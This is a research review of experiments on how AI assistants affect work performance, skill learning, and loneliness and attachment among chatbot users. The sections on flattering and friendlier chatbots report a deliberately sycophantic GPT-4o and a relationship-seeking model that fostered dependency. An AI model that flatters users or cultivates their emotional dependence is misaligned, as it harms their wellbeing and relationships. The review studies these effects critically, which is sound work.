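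The researchers in the Kenyan study argue in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) that even weak performers benefit from AI on narrow tasks because they can often use its output with little change, but people running a business must judge which advice to follow. The consultants' results also fit this explanation, since they did well when GPT-4's text was good enough to use and badly when they had to notice what it had missed.

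The effect of AI on users' work appears to depend on their judgement about the work, not about how to use AI. Consultants given an introduction to prompting made at least as many errors on the brand case as consultants who used AI without one. In Kenya, the assistant's effect did not differ significantly between business owners who already used ChatGPT every week and other owners.

But the Kenyan experiment sorted owners by revenue and profit, which depend on much more than judgement. A struggling owner may have a poor location or very little cash, which makes a failed discount harder to survive. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* mentions that firms in emerging markets often have fewer resources to absorb mistakes. Researchers could test the judgement explanation by giving a random half of the owners with the assistant a human coach to help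 them choose among its suggestions. If poor choices cause the loss, good coaching should reduce it. David Holtz, who worked on the Kenyan experiment, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help this way.

A third possibility is that an assistant harms people by disrupting a routine that already works, as it may have done for Alibaba's top-rated agents. Disruption could also explain why METR's returning developers seemed to slow down at first and speed up later, since they had months to reorganise their work around AI. However, the tools also improved over those months, and METR's data can't separate the two causes. Disruption doesn't explain the results in Kenya well, because the owners whose routines had worked best seem to have gained.

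## Controlled experiments on tasks and learning

Most of the field experiments measured people's work while they had an AI assistant. An assistant can improve that work but reduce the person's retained skill, meaning what they can do later without help. Suppose a student who never used an assistant would solve 6 of 10 problems in practice and 6 of 10 in the exam. With an assistant during practice, the same student solves 9 practice problems but then only 5 in the exam. The assistant has raised the student's assisted performance by 3 problems and lowered their retained skill by 1. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would conclude that the student had benefited.

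*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) compared 111 people who had AI help in one round of a board game with 100 who didn't. Players with help finished that round with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, and those without it finished with 21.5. In later rounds without help, the players who had used AI had no reliable advantage, yet they rated their own success higher than the others did. Those who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of -0.31). Weaker players may have relied on AI more, so this doesn't prove that AI weakened their play.

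### Closing the education gap

Studies inside firms reveal little about how AI's effects vary with education, because employers tend to hire people with similar schooling for the same job. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 2026) avoided this problem by recruiting 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 from survey panels in Argentina. The 520 less educated participants had finished high school and completed less than half of a further degree, if they had started one. The other 654 had completed more than half.

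Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria. They had to find the cause in a short report and reply with a solution. About half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Everyone then answered follow-up questions about the same problem without AI. This table gives average scores in standard deviations, with the less educated group without AI set at zero:

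| | Task without AI | Task with AI | Follow-up, after working without AI | Follow-up, after working with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 | 0 | 0.17 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The assistant helped both less educated and more educated people, and closed 75% of the gap between them on the task. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. In the follow-up, the gap was only a third smaller among people who had used AI than among those who hadn't, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

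Much of the narrowing of the gap probably came from participants submitting similar text. Among those who used the assistant, 64% submitted answers that included a full copy of text it had written, and less educated participants were 10 percentage points more likely to do so. If everyone had submitted the assistant's answer unchanged, the gap would have been zero whether or not anyone understood the problem.

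The less educated group's gain in the follow-up was statistically significant, and neither group did worse for having used AI. But the gain came from a question about the cause of the problem participants had just worked on, and AI had no effect on the two multiple-choice questions. Some people may have remembered the cause the assistant gave them. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Cruces and colleagues describe the result as short-run performance, "not durable skill formation".

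According to Cruces and colleagues, Noy and Zhang (2023) found that ChatGPT raised the quality of written work by 0.45 standard deviations in an experiment with 444 college-educated professionals. Weaker performers gained more, which narrowed the gap between them and stronger performers. By contrast, Roldan (2024), whom Cruces and colleagues also cite, found that more able participants gained more in a university debating competition.

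### When AI does the practice

Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied the use of GPT-4 among about 1,000 Turkish high-school mathematics students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with unrestricted access did 48% better on practice problems than students without access, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Bastani and colleagues also tested a version that gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions, which largely prevented the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

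A much shorter exposure can also lower later performance. In an experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with an assistant that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had been given the assistant did worse on these and gave up more often than those who had worked alone throughout. However, losing the assistant may have annoyed or discouraged them, so the test probably measured more than their skill with fractions.

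Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a skill that people might learn at work. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

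The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about 15% of the available marks, although Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%. The AI group was also not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant, in one case 11 minutes.

The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned by fixing their own errors. The AI group scored lower on average at every level of coding experience, but only four participants had three years of experience or less, so this is weak evidence about beginners.

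### Did asking for explanations help?

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 of the 26 programmers by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | Programmers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
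| Asked for all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then asked for all the code | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check code | 4 | 24% |

Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned access to the assistant, not how people used it. Their experiment therefore can't establish that asking for explanations protects learning, though they write that three of these patterns "preserve learning outcomes". Programmers who asked for explanations may have been more curious, more experienced or less hurried, and might have scored well whatever they asked.

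Suppose half of programmers are curious and would score 80% with or without AI, while the other half are in a hurry and would score 50% either way. If the curious ones ask AI for explanations and the hurried ones ask it for code, the AI users who ask for explanations will score 30 points higher, even though asking for explanations doesn't change anyone's score.

Comparing each type of user with the whole group that had no AI would still be misleading. That group contains both curious and hurried people, so its average score is 65%. AI would seem to raise scores by 15 points for people who ask for explanations and lower them by 15 points for the others, when its true effect on both is zero. A fair comparison would need to identify the curious and hurried people in both groups, using something measured before the experiment.

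Even if the differences in the table came entirely from how people used AI, they wouldn't show that asking for explanations is better than working without AI. The 12 programmers in the top three rows averaged about 69%, and the table's scores and group sizes imply an average of roughly 66% for the programmers without AI.

*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two randomized trials in an econometrics course at a Chilean university, where all students could use a chatbot built from the course materials. In the first, a randomly chosen third of the 303 students received emails encouraging them to use the chatbot before the midterm exam. The students who were emailed were 11 percentage points more likely to use it, but their grades were only 0.05 standard deviations higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

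The second trial, with 289 students, tested advice on how to use the chatbot. Before the final exam, about half of the students received emails that suggested treating it as a tutor. The emails suggested asking it to reason step by step, set practice questions and give feedback, and told students to check its answers. Grades rose by 0.22 standard deviations, and the share of students who passed rose by 13 percentage points from 65%. Among the business students, whose exam also included multiple-choice questions, the gain came from questions that required written reasoning.

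This is better evidence than a comparison of students' self-chosen habits, because the advice was randomly assigned. It still doesn't isolate the effect of asking for explanations, because the emails also made students use the chatbot more and may have prompted some to do more practice questions. The two trials also don't establish that advice works better than encouragement, since the 95% confidence interval for encouragement (about -0.17 to +0.28 standard deviations) includes the estimated effect of the advice. Gallegos doesn't report whether weaker students gained more or less than stronger ones.

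### When people learn more with AI

In some experiments, an ordinary AI tool improved learning without any special advice. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. All the students then took a short test without AI, and another a week later.

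On the first test, students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than students without it, who averaged 56%. On the second, they scored 5.1 points higher. The two gains are the same size in standard deviations (0.27) because scores varied less on the second test. Only about two-thirds of the students with access used AI, so the estimated effect of using it is larger, at 10 points on the first test. Some of the gain on the first test may come from cheating, which was more common among students with access. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for at most about a third of it.

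Contractor and Reyes also used chat records to separate students who had AI explain things from those who had it write for them. A week later, the students who had AI explain things scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than the group without access, and those who had it write for them scored 0.19 higher. In the October 2026 version, Contractor and Reyes again conclude that the gains last for students who get explanations and fade for those who have AI write. But there were probably fewer than 40 students of each type, so a difference of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. Students also chose how to use AI, which is the same flaw as in Shen and Tamkin's comparison.

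In one experiment in *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), 2,238 people had a short lesson on good professional writing. Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool, some practised alone, and some didn't practise. When everyone rewrote a new letter without AI, those who had practised with it did 0.38 standard deviations better than those who had practised alone. The advantage was about the same a day later. The AI group had also put less effort into practising, typing only about a quarter as much as those who practised alone.

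In another of the experiments, with 2,997 people, practising with AI improved later letters slightly more than personal feedback from professional editors did. Lira and colleagues then found that people who only looked at a letter revised by AI improved as much as those who practised with AI. People seem to have learned mainly from seeing a good example.

The scores in these experiments may overstate the benefit of practising with AI, because graders judged the letters by the same five writing principles that the tool used to revise them. The advantage was much smaller when other people chose which of two applicants they would rather interview. Letters by people who had practised with AI were chosen 54% of the time, and letters by people who had practised alone were chosen 50% of the time. People who had practised with AI had no advantage on this measure over those who had received feedback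 from editors.

### Why the results differ

Contractor and Reyes averaged 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found that AI raised learning by 0.18 standard deviations. The estimates varied widely and included a loss of 0.19 standard deviations among the Turkish students with unrestricted GPT-4.

A likely reason is that some kinds of practice teach more than others. People who practised cover letters alone did no better the next day than people who hadn't practised, so those who used AI missed little by doing less of the work themselves. At Middlebury, students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, which was probably good preparation for a test of facts and concepts. The Trio programmers who worked without AI, however, seem to have learned from errors that AI helped the others avoid. This would also explain why hints did less harm than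 full solutions in Turkey, since students given hints still had to solve the problems.

None of these experiments tested the explanation directly. A researcher could do so by letting a random half of learners use AI for any part of a task, and the other half only for the parts that teach little, such as typing up an answer.

### Prior ability or skill with AI?

If AI mainly replaced useful practice, the harm might depend more on how people used it than on their earlier grades. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, by Anand and Idan, proposes that skill at working with AI is what matters. In the experiment, 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates, were supposed to spend at least three hours a day for three days studying how large language models work. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the rest could use anything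 except language models.

Despite its title, the study measured learning rather than productivity. After the three days, the students took an exam with one page of notes allowed. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the others averaged 48%. But 20 students without ChatGPT dropped out before the exam, compared with 9 who had it. The true benefit is larger than 8 points if those who left were mainly weak students, and smaller if they were mainly strong students with other commitments.

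The benefit did not vary significantly with students' grades or prior knowledge, but it did vary with what Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence, the ability to write good prompts, judge the answers and refine them. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how they measured this competence. According to the description of the survey, students rated their own competence before random assignment, but according to the results section, Anand and Idan inferred it from behaviour and never asked students to rate it.

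A rating from before the experiment would be a valid moderator, though it might reflect confidence as much as skill. A score based on how students used ChatGPT during the experiment would risk post-treatment bias, and students who couldn't use ChatGPT would have no comparable score. Anand and Idan also don't report the size of the interaction. The abstract mentions "limited or even negative" returns for students with low competence, but without an estimate for these students, this is not good evidence that anyone was harmed.

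A list of topics to study in a recommended order may have helped beginners. Those with both ChatGPT and the list averaged 45%, against 38% for those with ChatGPT alone, and the list seemed to help students with low competence most. Both results were weakly significant. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

Some of the evidence that weaker learners do worse with AI comes from a logic-puzzle experiment in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026). The 132 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, had to put six objects in the right order. They solved some puzzles alone, then more with or without optional help, then a final set alone. The help came from a simulated AI that was always right and revealed the positions of either one object or three.

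The simulated AI that revealed three positions did not change average performance on the final puzzles. But the gap between people who had started out above and below the median was larger among those who had had it. This table shows how many objects they placed correctly per minute:

| Final puzzles | Stronger half | Weaker half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier help | 4.82 | 3.36 | 1.46 |
| Earlier help with three positions | 5.19 | 2.63 | 2.56 |

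Wu, Yao and colleagues conclude that this kind of help widened the gap, but they tested each gap separately and did not test whether one was larger than the other. Judging by its reported significance, the first gap alone has a standard error of about 0.75, so the increase of 1.10 could easily be due to chance.

The simulated AI that revealed only one position brought no immediate benefit, and the weaker half of participants did significantly worse on the final puzzles than similar people who had received no help. This is better evidence of harm to weak learners, but the tool was unhelpful and may mostly have interrupted their thinking.

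At Middlebury, AI raised first-test scores by only 0.06 standard deviations in the quarter of students with the lowest results on the SAT, a college admissions test, and by 0.40 in the third quarter. These groups are also small. The standard error is about 0.13 for the average effect and therefore about 0.25 for the effect in a quarter of the sample. The cover-letter experiment was ten times as large, and the benefit of AI did not vary significantly with people's initial writing skill.

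### Which learners are at risk

People who would have learned from practice but let AI do the work for them are most clearly at risk. Weak learners may be more likely to do this. In the puzzle experiment, among people given the more informative help, the weaker half asked for it on 37% of puzzles and the stronger half on 22%. The less educated adults in Argentina copied more of the assistant's text, and their work also improved the most. A manager or teacher who saw only the finished work might therefore be most impressed by the people who were practising least. But these experiments don't establish that weak learners lose more skill than strong ones.

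People don't reliably recognise how AI affects their learning. The board-game players overrated themselves after AI help, and people who practised cover letters with AI didn't notice that they had learned more. But the Trio programmers who used AI reported learning less than the others, and some said they felt lazy or wished they had paid more attention. Middlebury students who had used AI guessed, on average, that it had raised their scores on the second test by 3.8 percentage points, close to the measured effect of 5.1.

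A loss of skill also matters more to some people than to others. A programmer who will never use Trio again loses little by not learning it, but one who will have to debug AI-written code needs debugging skills, where Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap.

### What short experiments can't show

In most of these experiments, people used AI for about an hour or less, and researchers tested them the same day or within a week. Nobody knows whether a loss on a quiz after one session would disappear with a little more practice or grow over months of relying on AI. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, support agents who had used an AI assistant for months stayed faster during outages. People can therefore learn from AI at work, but those agents were answering real customers every day.

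The experiments also gave participants different incentives. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told participants to finish as fast as they could, which may have encouraged them to skip explanations. At Middlebury, students had nothing else to do during the 35 minutes, and AI did not change how long they studied. Contractor and Reyes note that students outside the lab often use AI to save time. If a student learns 12% more per hour with AI but studies for half as long, they learn 44% less in total (1.12 × 0.5 = 0.56).

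These experiments also mostly concern people learning something new, but experienced workers could lose skills they already have. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopies in several medical centres. Doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. Other changes over the same period, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some or all of the fall.

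The best test would randomly assign people to use AI or not for months, and regularly measure what they can do without it. This would be hard to do with experienced developers, since many already refuse to work without AI, as METR found.

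## Randomised trials of chatbot use, loneliness and attachment

Trials of chatbots and loneliness usually last two to four weeks, longer than most of the learning experiments. Researchers ask people to talk to a chatbot every day, or pay existing users to stop, and compare randomly assigned groups. Most of the concern is about heavy users and people who were lonely before they started. Either kind of user may finish a trial lonelier than other participants, but that alone doesn't show that the chatbot was the cause.

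### Heavier users finished lonelier

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to OpenAI's ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of the task, with no comparison group that went without a chatbot. Each version combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal subjects, impersonal subjects or a free choice of subject.

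The paper's first version, from March 2025, and its October revision report different effects for the nine conditions. All figures here come from the March version.

Participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, ranging from 1 minute for the lightest user to 28 for the heaviest. Over the four weeks, they became slightly less lonely but also saw slightly less of other people. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could have caused both changes, since the trial had no group without a chatbot.

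People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the trial. They were also more emotionally dependent on it, meaning that they felt they needed it and were distressed without it, and they used it more compulsively. All four associations were statistically significant after adjustment for age, gender and earlier scores, but the earlier scores for dependence and compulsive use came from the end of the first week, so they may already include some effect of the chatbot.

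### Why time spent is not a cause

Fang and colleagues chose the voice and the topic at random, but participants decided how long to talk. Three arrows show the problem, where each arrow means "leads to":

- A bad month → more time with the chatbot
- A bad month → more loneliness at the end
- More time with the chatbot → more loneliness at the end?

Researchers want to know whether the third arrow exists. Even if it doesn't, the first two are enough for heavy users to be lonelier than light users.

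Suppose 100 people start a trial with a loneliness score of 50, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness. During the month, half of them go through a break-up. They talk to the chatbot for 10 minutes a day and finish with a score of 60. The others talk to it for 4 minutes a day and finish at 50. The heavier users end up 10 points lonelier because of the break-ups. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't remove this difference, because everyone started at 50 and the break-ups came later.

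The bias can also make heavy use look beneficial. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker became less lonely over two months. The speaker may have kept them company, but people recovering from an illness or a bereavement may also have felt less lonely as they recovered and had more energy to use it.

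To measure the effect of time spent with a chatbot, researchers would have to assign that time at random, for example by asking half of the participants to talk to it for 5 minutes a day and the other half for 30.

The trial by Fang and colleagues provides a weak test of whether longer chatbot use makes people lonelier. People randomly assigned to the expressive voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those assigned to text. If extra minutes made people much lonelier, the expressive-voice group should have finished lonelier. The abstract of the October version reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions. However, the two groups differed by less than two minutes a day, and the voice may have had its own benefit that offset any harm.

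### Why the two versions may disagree

The March version reported that, on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people assigned to the neutral voice finished 0.04 points lower than people assigned to text, and people assigned to the expressive voice finished 0.03 points lower. Both voice groups were also less dependent on the chatbot than the text group. People assigned to talk about personal subjects finished 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but were less dependent.

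These comparisons adjusted for daily time with the chatbot, which the assigned voice had changed. Six minutes a day was normal for someone with the expressive voice but well above average for someone with text. An adjusted comparison at six minutes therefore matches ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users. Keen users tended to finish lonelier, so voice could seem to protect people from loneliness even if it had no effect. This is another case of post-treatment bias and a good reason to trust the October result more, whether or not it prompted the revision.

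The March version also reported that people with a strong tendency to become attached to others finished lonelier, and that people who had used companion chatbots before finished more dependent. Fang and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory. The lack of a group without a chatbot limits these findings too.

### Random doses of a friendlier AI

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

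Kirk and colleagues varied the model's warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal calculations as it generates text. Adding this vector made the replies warmer, with jokes, expressions of feeling, talk about the model itself and interest in the user. Subtracting it made them cold and formal. The researchers multiplied the vector by -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to give people five different levels of warmth. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or UK politics, and gave half of them an AI with memory of earlier conversations.

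The friendlier doses did not improve average wellbeing. Compared with the colder doses, they changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval -0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (-0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals rule out a large average effect in either direction, but some people could still have gained while others lost.

The topic of conversation seems to have made a small difference. People who discussed their emotional lives finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics (-0.11 to -0.01). Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once. Compared with them, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had not changed, so the emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than directly caused harm. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers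 did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

Friendliness had clearer effects on attachment. On scales from 0 to 100, it added 6.0 points to people's sadness when the week's conversations ended and 5.8 points to their intention to seek AI companionship in future. These effects were strongest at a dose of 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The median AI model released in 2025 had a level of friendliness equivalent to a dose of about 0.3.

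People found the friendlier AI 11 points more engaging than the colder one in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. A company that relied on ratings of first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people would enjoy a friendly assistant a month later.

### Wanting the AI more but liking it less

Research on addiction distinguishes liking something, which means enjoying it, from wanting it, which means feeling driven to have it again. A person can want something more and more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern by fitting two lines to each participant's answers over the month. The line for liking came from ratings after each conversation, and the line for wanting came from the weekly question about sadness. They then sorted people by whether each line rose or fell:

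| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less showed what Kirk and colleagues regard as signs of dependency.

To show how much the friendlier AI contributed, they used the number needed to harm, a measure from medicine. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

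Number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with exposure - share affected without it)

If 7% of patients get a rash on a drug and 2% get one on a placebo, the number needed to harm is 1 / (0.07 − 0.02) = 20. A smaller number means a greater risk.

About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had the friendlier AI rather than the colder one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The odds ratio in the paper implies that roughly 25% of people with the friendlier AI showed the pattern, compared with 21% with the colder one. About one more person showed it for every 11 who had both a friendlier AI and emotional conversations, compared with people who had neither, which corresponds to roughly 27% and 18%.

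The number needed to harm reflects only the net change. The same arithmetic used for the fraction harmed shows that the friendlier AI must have caused the pattern in at least 4% and at most 25% of people.

The figure of 23 comes from a comparison with a colder AI, so it doesn't measure the risk of using AI compared with not using it. Kirk and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which look only for an increase. The result for friendliness alone (p = 0.025) would be borderline significant in an ordinary two-sided test (p = 0.05). The evidence for friendliness combined with emotional conversations was stronger (p = 0.002).

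### What a personal trajectory can show

The figure of 23% is weaker evidence than the number needed to harm. The sorting used only the direction of each person's lines, so someone whose liking for the AI fell by a fraction of a point counts the same as someone whose liking fell sharply. The line for wanting was based on four answers to one question. Many lines must have been nearly flat, and chance could easily have decided whether those went up or down.

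In the table, wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%. If these changes were independent, 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41) would have shown both. Only 23% did, so liking and wanting tended to move together. Some of these people may have been becoming dependent, but the table doesn't establish that they were a distinct group.

Most of the rise in wanting also came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the AI. Some may simply have been sorry that the study was ending.

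Comparing the size of this group under different AIs is still valid because random assignment makes chance errors equally likely in each arm, so the number needed to harm is more reliable. But a trajectory can't be a moderator, because it is known only after the month ends. To protect people at risk, a company would need to predict their trajectories from characteristics measured at the start.

### Chatbots that seem human

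Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did measure such characteristics. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant average effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. However, a trial of this size had only about a one in four chance of detecting a modest effect of 0.2 standard deviations, unless earlier scores made the estimate more precise.

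On the first day, before learning their task, participants rated how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. Those who wanted these things more tended to see the chatbot as more human, for instance by attributing consciousness to it. People who saw it as more human reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends.

This finding reflects the size of the chatbot's perceived impact, not whether it was harmful or helpful. Participants rated the impact on a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, with 4 as neutral. Guingrich and Graziano measured its size as the distance from 4, so the most harmful and most helpful ratings both counted as 3. People who wanted company may have felt that the chatbot had a larger effect on their relationships, whether good or bad.

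How human the chatbot seemed is also not a true moderator, because people could judge it only after they had started talking to it. A pleasant first week could have both made the chatbot seem more human and improved people's mood with friends. Researchers could test whether seeming human changes the chatbot's effect by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that claims to have feelings or one that denies having them.

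### Chatbots that flatter

Even a chatbot that doesn't present itself as a friend can affect how people see their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of AI that agrees with whatever the user thinks. The 1,364 participants, all US adults, were split into four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the fourth had no assigned AI.

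People who used the flattering version finished less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral version, averaging 5.51 rather than 5.70 on a seven-point scale (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). The flattering-version group spent just as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends and family seem less understanding when an AI has been easy to talk to.

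Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether the effects differed by user characteristics they had chosen in advance. The effects were not significantly larger for people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. They conclude that flattery can affect typical users as well as vulnerable ones.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the checks do not rule out a vulnerable group. They covered the trial's main outcomes, such as whether people preferred to seek advice from AI, but satisfaction with social interactions was not a main outcome. The trial was also small for detecting such a group, with about 680 people in each comparison between two versions. If the effect of flattery were 0.2 standard deviations larger in the half of users with weaker networks, the trial would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference.

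### Paying people to stop using AI

A few weeks of short conversations with an assigned chatbot may have little in common with years of daily use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead studied existing users through a deactivation experiment, in which researchers pay people to stop using a product for a time. The researchers randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

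Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with one day without it (p = 0.028). People in the two-week group also met others in person more often and felt more supported. Their general wellbeing and emotional state did not change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment ended, when participants were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a final survey.

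For 84% of these people, productivity was the most common reason to use ChatGPT. Only about 3% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues think AI replaces small exchanges, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. In written answers, 8% of the two-week group mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

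The written answers also suggest that experiences varied. About 42% described better social interactions, another 42% described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed interactions. These answers are impressions, so they don't measure the fraction of participants harmed.

### Who agreed to stop, and who dropped out

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and 1,250 met their criteria. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The second requirement excludes the people who value AI most, just as METR's experiment lost developers who refused to work without it. Someone who needs AI for a job would probably decline, and someone whose only regular conversation is with a chatbot might too. People who already suspected they would be happier without AI may have been more willing to join. The result therefore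 applies to users who can give up AI fairly easily.

Dropout was also higher in the one-day group, where 74% of people completed the survey at the end of the experiment, compared with 86% in the two-week group. The bonus for complying may explain the difference, since it was less than $6 in the one-day group and $80 in the two-week group.

For every 100 people who started, the two-week group kept about 12 who would have dropped out if they had been in the other group. These 12 are 14% of the 86 who stayed. If giving up AI had no effect, they would have to become less lonely than the other participants by about 0.10 / 0.14 = 0.7 standard deviations to produce a difference of 0.10 standard deviations. That is a very large gap, so dropout probably doesn't explain the whole result. But a gap of only about 0.1 standard deviations would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

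Zhao and colleagues also used the shorter surveys from during the experiment, which more people answered. They got similar results when they gave extra weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out. This weighting can correct only for characteristics they measured, so it might not help if people left the one-day group because their social lives had become busier.

Participants also knew they had given up AI, and many will have guessed what the researchers expected. The one-day group reduces this problem because everyone gave up AI for some time, but people who gave it up for two weeks had more reason to look for a benefit.

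### Do heavy users lose more?

Zhao and colleagues found no relation between the benefit of stopping and how much time people said they had been spending with AI each day (a coefficient of 0.002, p = 0.97). If each minute with AI made people lonelier, someone who gave up two hours a day should have benefited more than someone who gave up 20 minutes.

This is a better test than the association Fang and colleagues found, because it compares heavy users who stopped with heavy users who carried on. A bad month that made people both lonelier and more inclined to use AI would be equally common in both groups. The different results suggest that at least some of the association came from lonelier people choosing to use the chatbot more.

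But the deactivation experiment doesn't rule out greater harm to heavy users. Everyone in it used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, about three times the average in the trial by Fang and colleagues, so it had no light users for comparison. People are also poor at estimating their screen time, which makes a real relationship harder to detect. If the estimate for daily time was about as precise as the one for account age, its confidence interval would run from roughly -0.09 to +0.09. With an interval that wide, people one standard deviation above the average in daily use might benefit almost twice as much as the average participant, or hardly at all.

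When people stopped using ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among those with older accounts (a coefficient of -0.109, p = 0.021). If that coefficient applies to one standard deviation of account age, loneliness fell by about 0.21 standard deviations (0.10 + 0.11) among people whose accounts were one standard deviation older than average, and didn't fall among people whose accounts were newer by the same amount.

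Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so giving it up changes more of their day. This fits the idea that AI gradually replaces contact with other people. But early users also differ from later ones in other ways, such as age and type of work, and any of these could explain the result instead. The result would only just remain significant after correcting for testing two characteristics, so another experiment is needed to confirm it.

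None of these trials randomly assigned people to spend several hours a day with a chatbot, and doing so would be hard to justify if researchers expected harm. An ethical alternative would be to help a randomly chosen half of very heavy users cut down, without asking them to stop completely.

### Do lonely users lose more?

The most encouraging evidence for lonely people comes from short experiments. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, people who were lonelier at the start felt less lonely after using the companion, while an ordinary AI assistant helped only slightly.

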